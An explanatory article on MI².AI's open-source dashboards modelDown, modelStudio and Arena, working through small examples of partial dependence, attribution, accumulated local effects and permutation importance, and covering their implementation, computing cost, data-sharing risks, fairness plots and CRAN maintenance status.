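# modelStudio, modelDown and Arena: MI².AI's dashboards for explaining machine-learning models

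## What do these dashboards explain, and who built them?

modelDown, modelStudio and Arena are open-source programs for examining predictive models. A predictive model takes facts about a case, such as a hospital patient's blood results, and returns a number, such as the probability that the patient will suffer a kidney injury. Each program computes many explanations of a model and lays them out on web pages that a person can browse. MI².AI, Przemysław Biecek's research group in Warsaw, released all three in 2019 and 2020. The group made them for models that learn from tables, with a row for each case and a column for each variable; large language models fall outside their scope.

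The dashboards help users understand why a model gave a particular answer, which can be unclear even when the model predicts well. A random forest, for example, averages the output of hundreds of decision trees, so it can't be read the way a formula with three coefficients can. Practitioners call such models black boxes. In *modelDown*, Romaszko, Tatarynowicz and colleagues (2019) add that rerunning several existing explanation tools after every change to a model is cumbersome and repetitive. They wanted a single command that would run them all.

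### The group and its packages

Biecek, a professor at the Warsaw University of Technology and the University of Warsaw, formed the group in 2016, according to its page *the team*. Most members come from the two universities' mathematics and computer science departments, as Biecek writes in *AI is broken, and we are here to fix it*. He has also led the Centre for Credible AI since it opened in June 2025, as Warsaw University of Technology (2025) announced.

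The dashboards belong to DrWhy.AI, the group's family of software packages, most of them for R, a programming language for statistics. The base package, DALEX, gives every model the same interface. Biecek, Maksymiuk and Baniecki (2026) call it the cornerstone of the rest in the package's own description, *moDel Agnostic Language for Exploration and eXplanation*. Other packages do the calculations: ingredients draws curves and ranks variables, iBreakDown divides a prediction among its inputs, and auditor studies a model's errors. A few, such as randomForestExplainer, work with only one kind of model. The dashboards sit on top of these packages and run a series of explanations automatically.

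Biecek co-authored all three. In *Juxtapose ML models in the Arena. Let the most credible one win!*, he credits Piotr Piątyszek with developing Arena. The release dates in the table come from the *modelDown*, *modelStudio* and *arenar* records in R Observatory, a tracker of R packages (arenar is Arena's R package).

| Tool | Authors | First on CRAN | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| modelDown | Kamil Romaszko, Magda Tatarynowicz, Mateusz Urbański, Przemysław Biecek | 15 June 2019 | Static website about one or more models |
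| modelStudio | Hubert Baniecki, Przemysław Biecek | 3 September 2019 | Interactive page about one model |
| Arena | Piotr Piątyszek, Przemysław Biecek | 27 July 2020 | Side-by-side comparison of several models |

CRAN, the Comprehensive R Archive Network, is the main public repository from which R users install packages. It tests each package automatically on several operating systems, expects the maintainer to fix any failures, and removes the package if they don't. In December 2025, for example, CRAN (2025) removed an unrelated package called model4you because nobody had corrected its faults despite reminders, though the old versions stayed in an archive. A package's presence on CRAN is therefore evidence that its code still runs, but little evidence that its plots can be trusted.

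modelDown and modelStudio also have short papers in the Journal of Open Source Software (JOSS), a peer-reviewed journal for research software. The papers are a small part of what its reviewers look at. According to JOSS's *About the Journal of Open Source Software*, the author of well-documented software should need no more than an hour to prepare one. JOSS's *Review checklist*, in its current form, has reviewers confirm that the program installs, that it does what its authors claim, and that it comes with documentation, tests and an open licence. It also asks for signs of impact, such as publications or outside use. No item asks whether people who use the software understand anything better, so acceptance by JOSS is no evidence that a dashboard helps its readers.

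### The DALEX explainer

Every calculation in the three tools uses a DALEX object called an explainer. It holds a model, a table of data with the known outcomes, and a prediction function, which is a short piece of code that takes rows of data and returns one number for each row. The function is needed because modelling packages return predictions in different formats.

Romaszko and colleagues show the difference in their sample code, which predicts whether an employee will leave a firm. One of their models is a random forest of 500 trees. Its package returns a table with a column of probabilities for each possible outcome, so they supply a function that selects the second column. The other two models are logistic regressions, a much simpler kind of model, which DALEX can query without a custom function. Once each model has its explainer, the same request works on all three and returns results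 in the same form, and one command passes them to modelDown together.

This arrangement makes the tools model-agnostic: they need only a model's inputs and predictions, not its trees, coefficients or network weights. The methods change some values in the table, call the prediction function and record the new predictions. *dalex* (Baniecki, Kretowicz and colleagues, 2020) brought the same design to Python, where one explainer class covers models from the widely used modelling libraries scikit-learn, TensorFlow, XGBoost and H2O.

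Probing a model from outside can show how its predictions respond to inputs, but not how the model works internally or what causes what in the world. *Ceteris-paribus Profiles*, a chapter of Biecek and Tomasz Burzykowski's textbook on these methods, states explicitly that a what-if question put to a model is a question about the model, and that finding out what would happen to a real patient also requires a causal model.

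### Six explanations of one small model

A model with two inputs is enough to show how the methods work and where they part company. Take

f(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x1·x2

and a dataset of three cases, (1, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 4). The product term is an interaction: how much x1 matters depends on the value of x2.

A ceteris paribus profile ("other things being equal") is a local explanation, one that concerns a single case. The software takes the case x*, replaces the value of one variable x<sub>j</sub> with a series of values z, leaves everything else alone and plots the predictions:

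g(z) = f(x* with x<sub>j</sub> set to z)

For the case (2, 4), varying x1 gives 2z + 4z, a straight line with slope 6. The other two cases give lines with slopes of 2 and 4.

Partial dependence is a global explanation, one that concerns a whole dataset. It is the average of the ceteris paribus profiles over all n cases:

G(z) = (g<sub>1</sub>(z) + g<sub>2</sub>(z) + … + g<sub>n</sub>(z)) / n

| Case (x1, x2) | Prediction | Ceteris paribus profile for x1 | Slope |
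|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2z | 2 |
| (1, 2) | 4 | 4z | 4 |
| (2, 4) | 12 | 6z | 6 |
| Average | 6 | 4z (partial dependence) | 4 |

Someone who saw only the partial dependence plot would conclude that one more unit of x1 adds 4 to the prediction. That is correct for the middle case, but it is double the true effect for (1, 0) and a third less than the true effect for (2, 4). If half the cases had a slope of 4 and half a slope of −4, the average would be a flat line, and x1 would appear to have no effect even though it changes every prediction. The group's tutorial *Step 9. Ceteris Paribus* warns that local behaviour may differ from the global curve in complex models, especially for unusual cases where data are sparse.

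The average is still useful, particularly for comparing models. *Partial-dependence Profiles*, another chapter of the textbook, notes that random forests tend to pull predictions towards the average at the extremes, and that overlaying two models' curves can reveal such behaviour.

Attribution methods instead measure how much of a single prediction is due to each variable. Break-down attribution starts from the average prediction, here 6, and fixes the variables one after another at their values in the chosen case. For (2, 4), setting x1 to 2 in all three rows changes the predictions to 4, 8 and 12. Their average is 8, so the method attributes the increase of 2 to x1. Setting x2 to 4 as well makes every prediction 12, so the method attributes the remaining 4 to x2.

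In the reverse order, setting x2 to 4 in all rows gives predictions of 6, 6 and 12. The average is again 8, so x2 gets a share of 2, and fixing x1 afterwards adds 4. The model, case and data haven't changed, but x2 now looks half as important as x1 instead of twice as important. This happens because the variables interact, and whichever is fixed last gets the extra amount they produce together.

Shapley values, an idea from game theory, address this problem by averaging the shares over the possible orders. Here, x1 and x2 each get a share of 3. Ten variables have more than three million orders, and the group's software averages over a random sample of them. The result no longer depends on an arbitrary choice of order, but the even split hides the interaction that made the order matter.

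In either method, the shares add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, which here is 12 − 6 = 6. *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* (Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek, 2020) omits the average and gives the sum as the prediction itself. The omission matters when reading a plot because the average depends on the data in the explainer. Removing the case (1, 0) raises the average prediction to 8, so the shares for (2, 4) must then add up to 4, even though neither the model nor the case has changed.

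Permutation importance is a global measure of how much a model's accuracy depends on a variable. The software shuffles one column of the table, which breaks the link between that variable and the outcome, and measures how much worse the predictions become. Suppose the true outcomes for the three cases were 2, 4 and 12, so that the model starts with no error. Averaged over every possible shuffle, the mean squared error rises to about 10.2 for x1 and to 12 for x2. By this measure x2 matters slightly more, although the two variables had equal Shapley values for (2, 4). The results are compatible because permutation importance measures errors across the dataset, while Shapley values break down a single prediction. Someone who saw only one of the plots could easily take it for the answer to both questions.

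### When variables move together

In the three cases above, x2 tends to be high when x1 is high (their correlation is about 0.87). Partial dependence does not account for this. To find the height of the curve at x1 = 2, it averages the predictions for (2, 0), (2, 2) and (2, 4), though only (2, 4) occurs in the data. This does no harm with a formula this simple. But a random forest trained without any cases like (2, 0) would have to extrapolate, and its prediction there would count as much in the average as one well supported by data.

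Baniecki and colleagues modelled the market value of footballers using data from the video game FIFA 20. Their partial dependence curve showed value falling about fivefold with age for players with established skills. But they suspected that younger players have lower skills. If so, the left end of the curve describes teenagers with the abilities of veterans, and there are few such players. They then plotted value against age in the raw data for comparison.

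Accumulated local effects are meant to stay closer to the cases that exist. The method divides the range of a variable into short steps. Within each step, it moves only the cases that lie there from one end of the step to the other and averages the changes in their predictions. Adding up these averages from left to right produces the curve. In the example, splitting the range of x1 at 1.5 puts (1, 0) and (1, 2), whose slopes average 3, in the lower half and (2, 4), whose slope is 6, in the upper half. Each step is half a unit wide, so the curve rises by 1.5 and then by 3, a total of 4.5, compared with 4 for partial dependence. The curve also bends upwards where partial dependence is straight, because the cases with a high x1 also have a high x2.

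This only partly solves the problem, because the answer depends on the width of the steps. A single step from 1 to 2 would include all three cases and return the same 4 as before. Narrow steps keep the altered cases realistic but leave few of them to average, and the upper half of this curve is based on only one. The group's R code replaces hard steps with a smoothing width that the user can change, according to *Effects and Importances of Model Ingredients*, the manual of the ingredients package. By default, the code's accumulated curves also start at 0. Unlike in partial dependence, their height is therefore not an average prediction, so only their rises and falls are meaningful.

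The curve also doesn't describe any single case. Moving (1, 0) to x1 = 2 raises its prediction by 2, far less than 4.5. The remedy applies only to this type of plot. Break-down, Shapley values and permutation importance, as computed above, all evaluate the model at combinations such as (2, 0), so they share the weakness of partial dependence.

So each plot misses something, but not always the same thing. With the ceteris paribus profile for (2, 4) next to the partial dependence curve, a reader can see that the slope is 6 for this case but 4 on average, and infer that the effect of x1 depends on something else in the model. A correlation plot of the raw data would show which parts of the curves to distrust. Baniecki and colleagues make this case for putting several explanations on one screen, a practice they call Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis. modelDown applies it mostly to global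 explanations, modelStudio adds local ones for cases the user selects, and Arena shows plots of competing models side by side.

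## How do modelDown and modelStudio turn a model into a web page?

Both packages do all their calculations in R, then write ordinary HTML that a colleague without R can open in a browser. modelDown's pages are static, but clicking in one plot on modelStudio's page changes the others.

### modelDown: a website made from templates

Romaszko and colleagues based modelDown on pkgdown, a program that turns an R package's documentation into a website. modelDown does the same for predictive models. It sends each explainer to DALEX and several related packages, which return plots and tables. The whisker package then inserts these into HTML templates. The plots are fixed images, so a reader can't switch to a different variable or case.

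A single function does all this. Its manual, by Biecek, Tatarynowicz and colleagues (2020), lists few settings besides the explainers: which parts of the site to include, where to save it, what to call the archive of results, and whether to open the site at the end. By default the site has five tabs.

| Tab | Contents |
|---|---|
| Auditor | Plots of residuals, the gaps between the true outcomes and the predictions |
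| Model performance | The distribution of residuals for each model, side by side |
| Feature importance | How much each model relies on each variable |
| Feature response | Partial dependence curves, or Factor Merger plots for variables made up of categories |
| Drifter | Differences between a pair of models and their data |

Romaszko and colleagues illustrate the importance tab with four models of who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Gender is the most important variable in three of them, but other variables rank higher in the fourth, a k-nearest-neighbours model, which predicts from the most similar passengers. Romaszko and colleagues take this as a hint that the fourth model may not be the best one for these data. The hint is weak, since three models can share a mistake, and the performance tab is a better place to check this.

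The drifter tab needs two models to compare. In the staff-turnover example, Romaszko and colleagues fit one logistic regression to the first 4,000 rows of the table and another to the rows from number 4,000 onwards. They put the two explainers in a list, which tells modelDown to treat them as a pair, and pass the random forest separately:

`modelDown(explainer_ranger, list(explainer_glm1, explainer_glm2))`

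Drift is a change over time in the data or in the relationships between variables. According to R Observatory's *drifter* record, the package behind the tab measures drift by comparing the distributions of each variable in the two datasets, the residuals of the two models, and their partial dependence curves. If the later rows described more recent employees, a difference in the distributions would mean that the workforce had changed. A difference in the partial dependence curves would mean that the models had learned different relationships, say between salary and leaving. But the example splits the table by row number, and rows needn't be in order of date, so it shows how to request the check rather than a real case of drift.

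modelDown also saves its results with archivist, a package for storing R objects. A colleague can load an explainer from this archive into R, inspect the software versions behind it and reproduce the results. That is a real advantage over a folder of images. It also carries a risk, because an explainer contains its data: whoever shares the archive of a hospital model may be sharing patients' records.

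### What modelStudio changed

Four months after the modelDown paper, Baniecki and Biecek (2019) criticised tools like modelDown in *modelStudio* for concentrating on global explanations and offering a "monotonous experience". The first criticism is correct, since none of modelDown's tabs explains an individual prediction. An employer could learn from the site that salary matters to the model overall, but not why the model expects a particular employee to leave. The second criticism is a matter of taste, and the modelStudio paper contains no evidence from users.

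Baniecki and Biecek's first version offered seven plots. The three local plots showed break-down attributions, Shapley values and ceteris paribus profiles. The three global plots showed permutation importance, partial dependence and accumulated local effects. The seventh showed the distribution of a variable in the data. Later versions added three more, which plot the true outcomes, their averages and the model's residuals against a chosen variable. These help a reader see whether a curve reflects a pattern in the data or only the model's behaviour.

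The page opens as a grid of four panels, with permutation importance in the first and the others empty. The reader fills an empty panel by choosing a plot from a menu. Clicking a bar in the importance plot, or in either attribution plot, selects that variable for every panel that shows one variable at a time. A drop-down list selects the case for the local plots. In Baniecki and Biecek's example, which also uses the Titanic data, the list contains four passengers, labelled Lucas, James, Thomas and Nancy. A reader who picks Nancy and clicks the bar for age can compare Nancy's ceteris paribus profile for age with the average curve in the next panel. Hovering over a plot's "D" symbol shows a short description of the method.

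modelStudio gave up some of what modelDown could do. Its page has no side-by-side comparison of models and no test for drift, so it complements the older package more than it replaces it.

### From one call to one HTML file

Once the explainer exists, `modelStudio(explainer)` is enough to build the page. modelStudio's source code shows what happens after that call.

The function first checks that the explainer includes data and known outcomes. It rejects models that return a separate probability for each of several classes, because every plot needs one number per case. A user whose model predicts three classes has to write a prediction function that returns the probability of just one of them. If the data also has a column for the outcome, the function removes it, since otherwise the page would treat the outcome as an input.

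The next step is to choose cases for the local plots. Users can supply their own. Otherwise, the function sorts the rows by prediction and takes three at even intervals: the lowest, one from the middle and the highest. The tutorial *modelStudio - perks and features* (Baniecki, 2023) shows how to request a different number. The default selection quickly shows the range of the model's predictions but ignores errors. The model may be right about all three cases, so choosing cases by hand is better for investigating its mistakes.

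The function then computes the global explanations once and the local ones for each case. For a yes-or-no outcome, it normally measures permutation importance by the drop in AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The bars therefore show how much each variable helps the model rank cases correctly, but not whether a predicted risk of 20% is really 20%. If a calculation fails, the function issues a warning and continues, so the page can appear with a plot missing.

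Finally, R packs the numbers into JSON, a text format that browsers can read. The r2d3 package combines them with a stylesheet and with scripts for D3.js, a JavaScript library that draws interactive graphics in the browser. R has already computed the statistics, so when a reader clicks a bar, the browser looks up numbers in the page without calling the model. This is what Baniecki and Biecek mean by a "serverless" site. The user can save the site as one HTML file with a button in RStudio, a popular editor for R, or with an r2d3 command.

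Models built in Python need extra steps. In an example from ModelOriented, the name under which the group publishes its code, the user wraps a scikit-learn support-vector model in a dalex explainer and saves it in Python's pickle format. The user then loads the file in R with the reticulate package and passes the explainer to modelStudio like any other. The explainer must already contain its predictions and residuals, or modelStudio stops with an error. The user needs both Python and R installed to build the page, but readers can view it without them.

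### The price of computing everything beforehand

Since the browser can't call the model, R has to prepare every curve that a reader might click on. Baniecki and Biecek concede that this may take a while. modelStudio's *Interactive Studio for Explanatory Model Analysis*, the function's manual page, lists the settings that control the work:

- N, 300 by default, is the number of rows used for partial dependence and accumulated local effects.
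- N_fi is the number of rows for permutation importance. It is ten times N, or 3,000.
- N_sv is the number of rows for Shapley values. It is three times N, or 900.
- B, 10 by default, is the number of random orders for Shapley values. It also sets the number of shuffles for permutation importance, unless the user gives a separate value.

The table below estimates the number of predictions for a model with ten numeric variables, 3,000 rows of data and the usual three cases. modelStudio's code doesn't set the number of points on each curve, so the estimate assumes 101, the default in the ingredients package. For break-down, the estimate assumes that iBreakDown goes through the variables twice, first one at a time to choose an order and then in that order. It leaves out small extras such as the unshuffled predictions used as a baseline.

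| Explanation | Calculation | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 3,000 rows × 10 variables × 10 shuffles | 300,000 |
| Partial dependence | 300 rows × 10 variables × 101 points | 303,000 |
| Accumulated local effects | 300 rows × 10 variables × 101 points | 303,000 |
| Shapley values | 900 rows × 10 variables × 10 orders × 3 cases | 270,000 |
| Break-down | 3,000 rows × 10 variables × 2 passes × 3 cases | 180,000 |
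| Ceteris paribus | 10 variables × 101 points × 3 cases | 3,030 |
| Total | | about 1.4 million |

This would take about 14 seconds for a model that handles 100,000 rows a second, and 23 minutes for one that needs a millisecond per row.

Unlike the other methods, break-down isn't limited by N or B. The code runs it on every row in the explainer, so the number of predictions it needs grows with the data. With 100,000 rows, it would need 6 million of a total of about 7.2 million predictions, so lowering N would barely help. Giving the explainer a random sample of the data would help more, though it would slightly shift the average prediction from which the attributions start.

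For smaller tables, N and B do make a difference. Baniecki's tutorial suggests N = 200 and B = 5 for a faster page, which would bring the estimate for 3,000 rows down to about 780,000. The slower, more precise alternative, N = 500 and B = 15, gives an estimate of about 2.3 million. The group has moved towards speed, lowering N from 500 to 400 and then to 300, and B from 25 to 15 and then to 10, according to ModelOriented's change log.

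These savings make the results less precise. For a ten-variable model, the default page averages only ten of the millions of possible orders. If the variables interact strongly, a second run with different random orders can produce visibly different Shapley values for the same case. The sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of B, so halving it takes 40 orders instead of ten. Rebuilding the page once or twice is an easy way to check whether the ranking of the bars is stable.

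Readers also can't add cases themselves, so someone who wants to know about a fifth passenger on the Titanic page has to ask its author. The author can add cases without recomputing the global plots, and can spread the local calculations over several processor cores; Baniecki's tutorial does this for 16 cases on four cores. The author can also put the dashboard inside Shiny, R's framework for web applications, but then someone has to keep an R session running. Arena has a live mode that computes explanations on request.

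### Data and telemetry in the page

A saved modelStudio page can include data its author didn't intend to publish, because the plots of raw data and residuals are on by default and, according to the manual, add the data to the dashboard. Setting `eda = FALSE` leaves out these plots. The page still isn't anonymous, because it explains the predictions for particular cases. For confidential data, the safest course is to switch off the data plots and explain invented cases.

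Telemetry, the collection of usage information, is also on by default. modelStudio's code records when the page was built and how long that took, the package version, the values of N and B, and the dashboard's dimensions and animation speed. It also records the type of model, whether the calculation ran in parallel, the numbers of rows, variables and explained cases, and the page's showcase name if the author has given it one. The manual describes this information as useful for development and not sensitive. It isn't sensitive for most purposes, since it includes no data values or variable names, but a company might still prefer not to disclose what kind of model it uses or how many customers are in its table. To turn the collection off, the author has to set `telemetry = FALSE` when building the page.

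### Upkeep in late 2026

Neither package is under active development, but modelStudio is in much better condition. The figures below come from R Observatory's records, from July 2026 for modelDown and October for modelStudio.

| | modelDown | modelStudio |
|---|---|---|
| Latest CRAN release | 1.1, 15 April 2020 | 3.1.2, 21 February 2023 |
| Number of releases | 2 | 18 |
| CRAN checks | 13 of 13 with notes | 13 of 13 passed |
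| Downloads over the past year | 3,200 | 6,300 |
| Last activity in the code repository | 25 March 2026 | 31 August 2023 |

modelStudio failed two checks on 11 July 2026, but a week later it passed them all again without a new release. The fault was therefore probably in another package or in CRAN's own systems. The episode shows how a package can go three years without a release and still work, as long as the software around it doesn't change in the wrong way. Installing modelStudio brings in 59 other packages, so there are plenty of places where that could happen.

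modelDown has had more trouble. CRAN first removed it on 3 April 2020 because of errors in its examples, and version 1.1 restored it twelve days later. In 2026 CRAN set a new deadline: its page for modelDown asked for corrections before 31 July. The page did not specify which problems had to go. A check by the R Project in March had produced a note about faulty markup in the help page, which would be a small thing to repair. Notes are the mildest complaint that the checks produce.

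modelDown is not among the packages that R Observatory (2026) lists as removed from CRAN between 1 and 5 August. By 24 October, R Observatory listed no CRAN package that depended on drifter. An older CRAN page for Biecek's drifter (2019) lists modelDown as the only package that imports it. The most likely explanation is that CRAN removed modelDown between 5 August and 24 October. A new version of modelDown that no longer used drifter would also explain the change, but it would be the package's first release in six years.

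If CRAN has removed modelDown, the usual installation command no longer works. The old versions should remain in CRAN's archive, and the group's own package repository has also carried version 1.1. That repository lists 147 direct and indirect dependencies for modelDown, so a user who installs it this way may have to fix incompatibilities alone. Websites that modelDown has already generated will still open, since they need only a browser, but reloading the archived results requires working copies of R and archivist.

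## How does Arena compare several models?

Arena consists of a web application at arena.drwhy.ai, which draws the plots in the user's browser, and separate software that runs next to the models and supplies the numbers. This software is the arenar package in R or the `Arena` class of dalex in Python. The web application can load results for any number of models, whereas a modelStudio page contains its own results and covers one model.

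The application runs on Vue.js, a JavaScript framework, according to Biecek's announcement. The link that opens it ends with the address of the data, which can be a file or a running server. A variant of the link adds more data to an open page. *arena live*, a short guide in the arenar package, uses this variant to add a model from a second server. An R model and a Python model should therefore be able to appear on the same page, though one of the servers would need a different port because the R and Python packages both use port 8181 by default.

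### The Titanic example

The group's introductory example predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The user first trains three models on the passenger table in DALEX: a random forest, a logistic regression and a gradient-boosting model, which adds up 500 small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Once each model has its explainer, the rest takes a few lines:

```r
create_arena(live = TRUE) %>%
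  push_model(forest) %>%
  push_model(boosting) %>%
  push_model(logistic) %>%
  push_observations(passengers) %>%
  run_server()
```

The first line makes an empty container, and the next three add the models. `push_observations` adds three invented passengers, none with relatives aboard, as cases for the local explanations. The last line starts the server and opens the dashboard.

| Name | Class | Gender | Age | Fare | Boarded at |
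|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johny D | First | Male | 8 | 72 | Southampton |
| Henry | Third | Male | 42 | 10 | Belfast |
| Mary | First | Female | 12 | 50 | Belfast |

The dashboard offers the same six explanations as modelStudio, along with plots of each model's performance. The user can view the same type of plot side by side for different models or passengers.

According to the manual, *Arena for the Exploration and Comparison of any ML Models* (Piątyszek and Biecek, 2020), arenar rejects a second model with the same label, so two versions of one algorithm need distinct labels. It accepts models with several classes, which modelStudio does not, and splits each model into one yes-or-no model per class.

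### Reading one plot for three models

The comparison is useful because the three models can't all learn the same patterns. Logistic regression adds up a score, the log-odds of survival, and converts it to a probability. In this example each year of age changes the score by the same amount, so the predicted probability can only rise with age or only fall. The tree-based models can fit sudden steps and reversals. Suppose both tree-based models showed predicted survival dropping sharply at about 15, while the logistic curve sloped gently downwards. A reader would suspect that the logistic regression had smoothed over a difference between children and adults. The model's developer could add a variable for children to the regression and check whether its curve moved closer to the other two.

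Interactions between variables are harder to spot. Gradient-boosting models can capture them, but the gbm package builds single-split trees by default, and the example keeps that default. Its boosting model is therefore additive, like the logistic regression, so a given change in age shifts every passenger's score by the same amount. Of the three models, only the random forest can capture a different effect of age for men and women.

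Even an additive model can produce curves with different slopes when the plot shows probabilities. Suppose Henry's score is 0 and Mary's is 3, which correspond to probabilities of 50% and 95%. If a change in age lowers both scores by 1, Henry's probability falls by 23 percentage points to 27%, while Mary's falls by only 7 to 88%. So a difference in slope is weak evidence of an interaction here. Crossing curves are much stronger evidence, because in an additive model the same passenger has the higher curve at every age.

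The three models may well give different predictions for Johny D, an eight-year-old travelling alone in first class. Probably few real passengers resembled him, so each model has to extrapolate, and each does so differently. If the predictions differed widely, that would be a good reason not to trust any of them.

The example doesn't compare the models fairly, because each explainer contains the rows used to train its model. A random forest partly memorises its training data, so its performance plots will look better than they would for new passengers. For a fair comparison, all the explainers should contain the same set of rows, which none of the models has seen. iBreakDown can also choose a different order of variables for each model, so Shapley values are safer than break-down plots for comparing models.

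### Live mode and static mode

The example above uses live mode, in which the server calculates a plot when the reader requests it. In static mode, arenar calculates everything as the user adds models and cases, and the page can then work without R.

| | Live mode | Static mode |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | On request | Beforehand |
| Editing a case | Possible | Impossible |
| R or Python session | Must keep running | Needed only to prepare the results |
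| Sharing | Others need access to the server | Others need a link to the results file |

*Step 10. Model Deployment*, part of the group's tutorial, recommends live mode for many models and large datasets. Both increase the number of plots. The Titanic table, for example, has seven variables, so each model needs 15 global plots (one for importance and two curves per variable) and nine local plots per passenger. Three models and three passengers require 126 plots. With 100 passengers the total would be 2,745, most of which nobody would open.

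R users have to choose a mode when they create the arena. In Python, one object supports both modes, according to *Package dalex*, the documentation of version 1.4.0. The object calculates plots on request while the server runs, and calculates any missing ones when the user saves or uploads the results.

Live mode also lets the reader edit a case and watch the charts change. ResponsibleML's *What will happen if I change this a little*, the blog post introducing this feature, demonstrates it on footballers from the FIFA data. A panel lists each player's details, and the reader can change any value that the models use. The reader can also change several values together, whereas a ceteris paribus profile varies one variable at a time. For example, moving Henry to first class while leaving his fare at 10 creates an odd passenger, but in live mode the reader can raise the fare as well.

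### Where a shared dashboard keeps its data

An R user shares a static dashboard by calling `upload_arena`, which stores the results on GitHub as a "secret gist", a small file with a hard-to-guess address, and opens the dashboard with that address in the link. The file goes into the user's own GitHub account, since *Package {gistr}*, the manual for the uploading package, describes a sign-in step. Python's `upload` method uses GitHub in the same way.

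Secret gists aren't confidential. According to GitHub's *Creating gists*, they don't appear in other people's searches, but anyone who discovers the address can read them. GitHub (2025) says it's a common misconception that gists can be private. Everyone who receives the Arena link also receives the address of the results file, and can copy the file or pass it on. Deleting the gist later won't remove those copies.

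By default, the file reveals the details of every case the user has added, and ResponsibleML encourages users to attach extra columns that the models don't need. If the user adds a dataset for the data plots, each scatter plot can show up to 150 individual points.

It is safer to use `save_arena`, which writes the results to a file on the user's own disk, or live mode, where the server by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. The application still comes from an outside website, but an organisation with strict rules can build its own copy from the code in ModelOriented's *Arena* and give either package the new address.

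### Fairness, subsets and the funnel plot

Besides editing, version 0.2.0 of arenar added three new groups of plots for CRAN users. The simplest plots show the data themselves, either as the distribution of one variable or as two variables plotted against each other.

The fairness plots use MI².AI's fairmodels package. The user picks a variable that divides people into groups, such as gender, and names one group as privileged. The Fairness Check plot compares the other groups with the privileged one on several measures, and a line that reaches a red zone indicates a large disparity. The user can change the privileged group and the cutoff, the probability above which a prediction counts as a yes. By default, the cutoffs run from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05.

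The result can depend on the cutoff. Suppose a model gives four men probabilities of 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and four women 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. At a cutoff of 0.5, three men and two women get a yes, so the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's. At 0.75, one man and one woman get a yes, so the rates are equal. The test should use the cutoff the organisation will apply, because trying others until the red zones are clear doesn't show that the model is fair at that cutoff.

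ResponsibleML interprets a line that leans left as bias against the unprivileged group, and one that leans right as the opposite. This is correct when a positive prediction benefits the person, as it does for a loan applicant. If the model predicts reoffending, a group with fewer positive predictions is treated more leniently, so the interpretation has to be reversed. Ratios can also make small gaps look large. If a model wrongly accepts 1% of one group and 2% of another, the ratio is 2, but the gap is only one percentage point. The Metric Scores plot shows the underlying values.

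The Subset Performance plot splits the data by one variable, for example into age bands, and compares the model's accuracy or error in each part with its result for the whole dataset. It would reveal poor predictions for young children even if the overall score were good. But arenar merges any category with less than 1% of the rows into "Other", so in a table of 10,000 patients, an ethnic group with 80 members would not appear separately. The user can lower the threshold with the `funnel_cutoff` setting, but results for smaller groups are noisier. With 80 patients and an accuracy of about 90%, the standard error is more than three percentage points.

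The funnel plot, already available in the previous release, uses the same kind of subsets but shows how other models perform relative to one main model. ResponsibleML suggests using it to compare an easily understood model with a strong black box. If the logistic regression performed as well as the random forest for every group of passengers except children, its developer could try to improve it for children and perhaps no longer need the random forest.

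### Publication and upkeep

Arena doesn't appear to have its own paper. In the 2020 preprint of the dalex paper, Baniecki and colleagues describe it in one sentence as a live dashboard for comparing models with all of dalex's features, and cite the software itself. The final version of the dalex paper appeared in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2021. Unlike modelDown and modelStudio, which each went through a JOSS review, Arena has had no equivalent review of its own.

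The R package, arenar, had only two CRAN releases, 0.1.8 in July 2020 and 0.2.0 on 1 October 2020. In August 2026, CRAN asked on the package's page for corrections before the end of the month. CRAN (2026) archived the package on 12 October because nobody had made them despite reminders. R Observatory recorded one failed check in June and another in September, and each cleared up within a day. The last recorded results before the removal were 13 notes and no errors, so notes alone can apparently lead to removal. That makes it more likely that modelDown, which also had 13 notes and a missed deadline, was removed the same way.

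arenar is still fairly easy to install. ModelOriented's own package repository has version 0.2.0 built for current versions of R, and its checks there produce notes but no errors. Installation brings in 88 other packages. The code is also on GitHub, and `remotes::install_github("ModelOriented/Arenar")` installs it from there.

The Python version is better maintained. Baniecki and colleagues added Arena to dalex in November 2020 and kept extending it for a year, adding plots that summarise Shapley values across many cases and a fairness plot for models that predict quantities. The last Arena fix listed in the change log, from February 2023, restored missing data plots. The log lists no removal of the Arena class up to version 1.8.0 of January 2026, so dalex almost certainly still includes it. That release also fixed an outdated dependency that had been breaking dalex. arenar no longer gets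 this kind of maintenance, so Python is the safer choice for a new project.

Both packages still depend on the web application. ModelOriented's repository lists the application's address as arena.drwhy.ai, but the site may not be up. If the site goes down, links to shared dashboards will stop working even if the results files survive on GitHub. A user could then build the application locally with npm, JavaScript's package manager, and open the same files in it.

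## Who are the dashboards for, and do they help people judge a model?

MI².AI aims its dashboards at everyone who has to trust or check a model, including people who can't program. But the one user study behind the approach had only 30 participants, most of them students, who judged a model's predictions from fixed screens of plots. They did better with two plots than with one, but hardly better with four than with two.

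### The intended users

Baniecki and colleagues match different plots to different users. Developers need plots of the data, which help them find outliers and build better models. Validators, who check whether a model behaves as expected, mostly use global explanations. Local explanations help developers debug and help an organisation justify a decision to the person it affects. Baniecki and colleagues also recommend the approach to outside auditors.

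They list four barriers for these users: the need to program, to understand the mathematics behind the explanations, to know the field, and to examine each model by hand. They propose an interactive, customisable and automated dashboard. The reader can ask follow-up questions and choose which plots to see, and the developer can regenerate the whole page after every change to the model.

The dashboards help a lot with the programming and labour of explaining a model, but much less with the mathematics. A nurse can click a bar in modelStudio without writing any code, but still has to understand what the bar measures. Baniecki and colleagues report, from their own experience and users' feedback, that working with modelStudio is "engaging and effective". They give no data to support this, and everyone in their study had experience of machine learning.

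### A grammar of explanations

Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis (IEMA) starts from the idea that each explanation raises a new question, which a different kind of plot can answer. Baniecki and colleagues classify 17 methods by what they explain (the data, the model or a single case) and how they explain it. "Parts" methods divide a quantity among the variables, "profile" methods show the effect of changing one variable, and "distribution" methods show which values are common.

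| | Parts | Profile | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Correlations, network graphs | Scatter plot, mosaic plot | Histogram, box plot, bar plot |
| Model | Permutation importance and two alternatives | Partial dependence, accumulated local effects, SHAP dependence | |
| Single case | Break-down, Shapley values, LIME | Ceteris paribus | |

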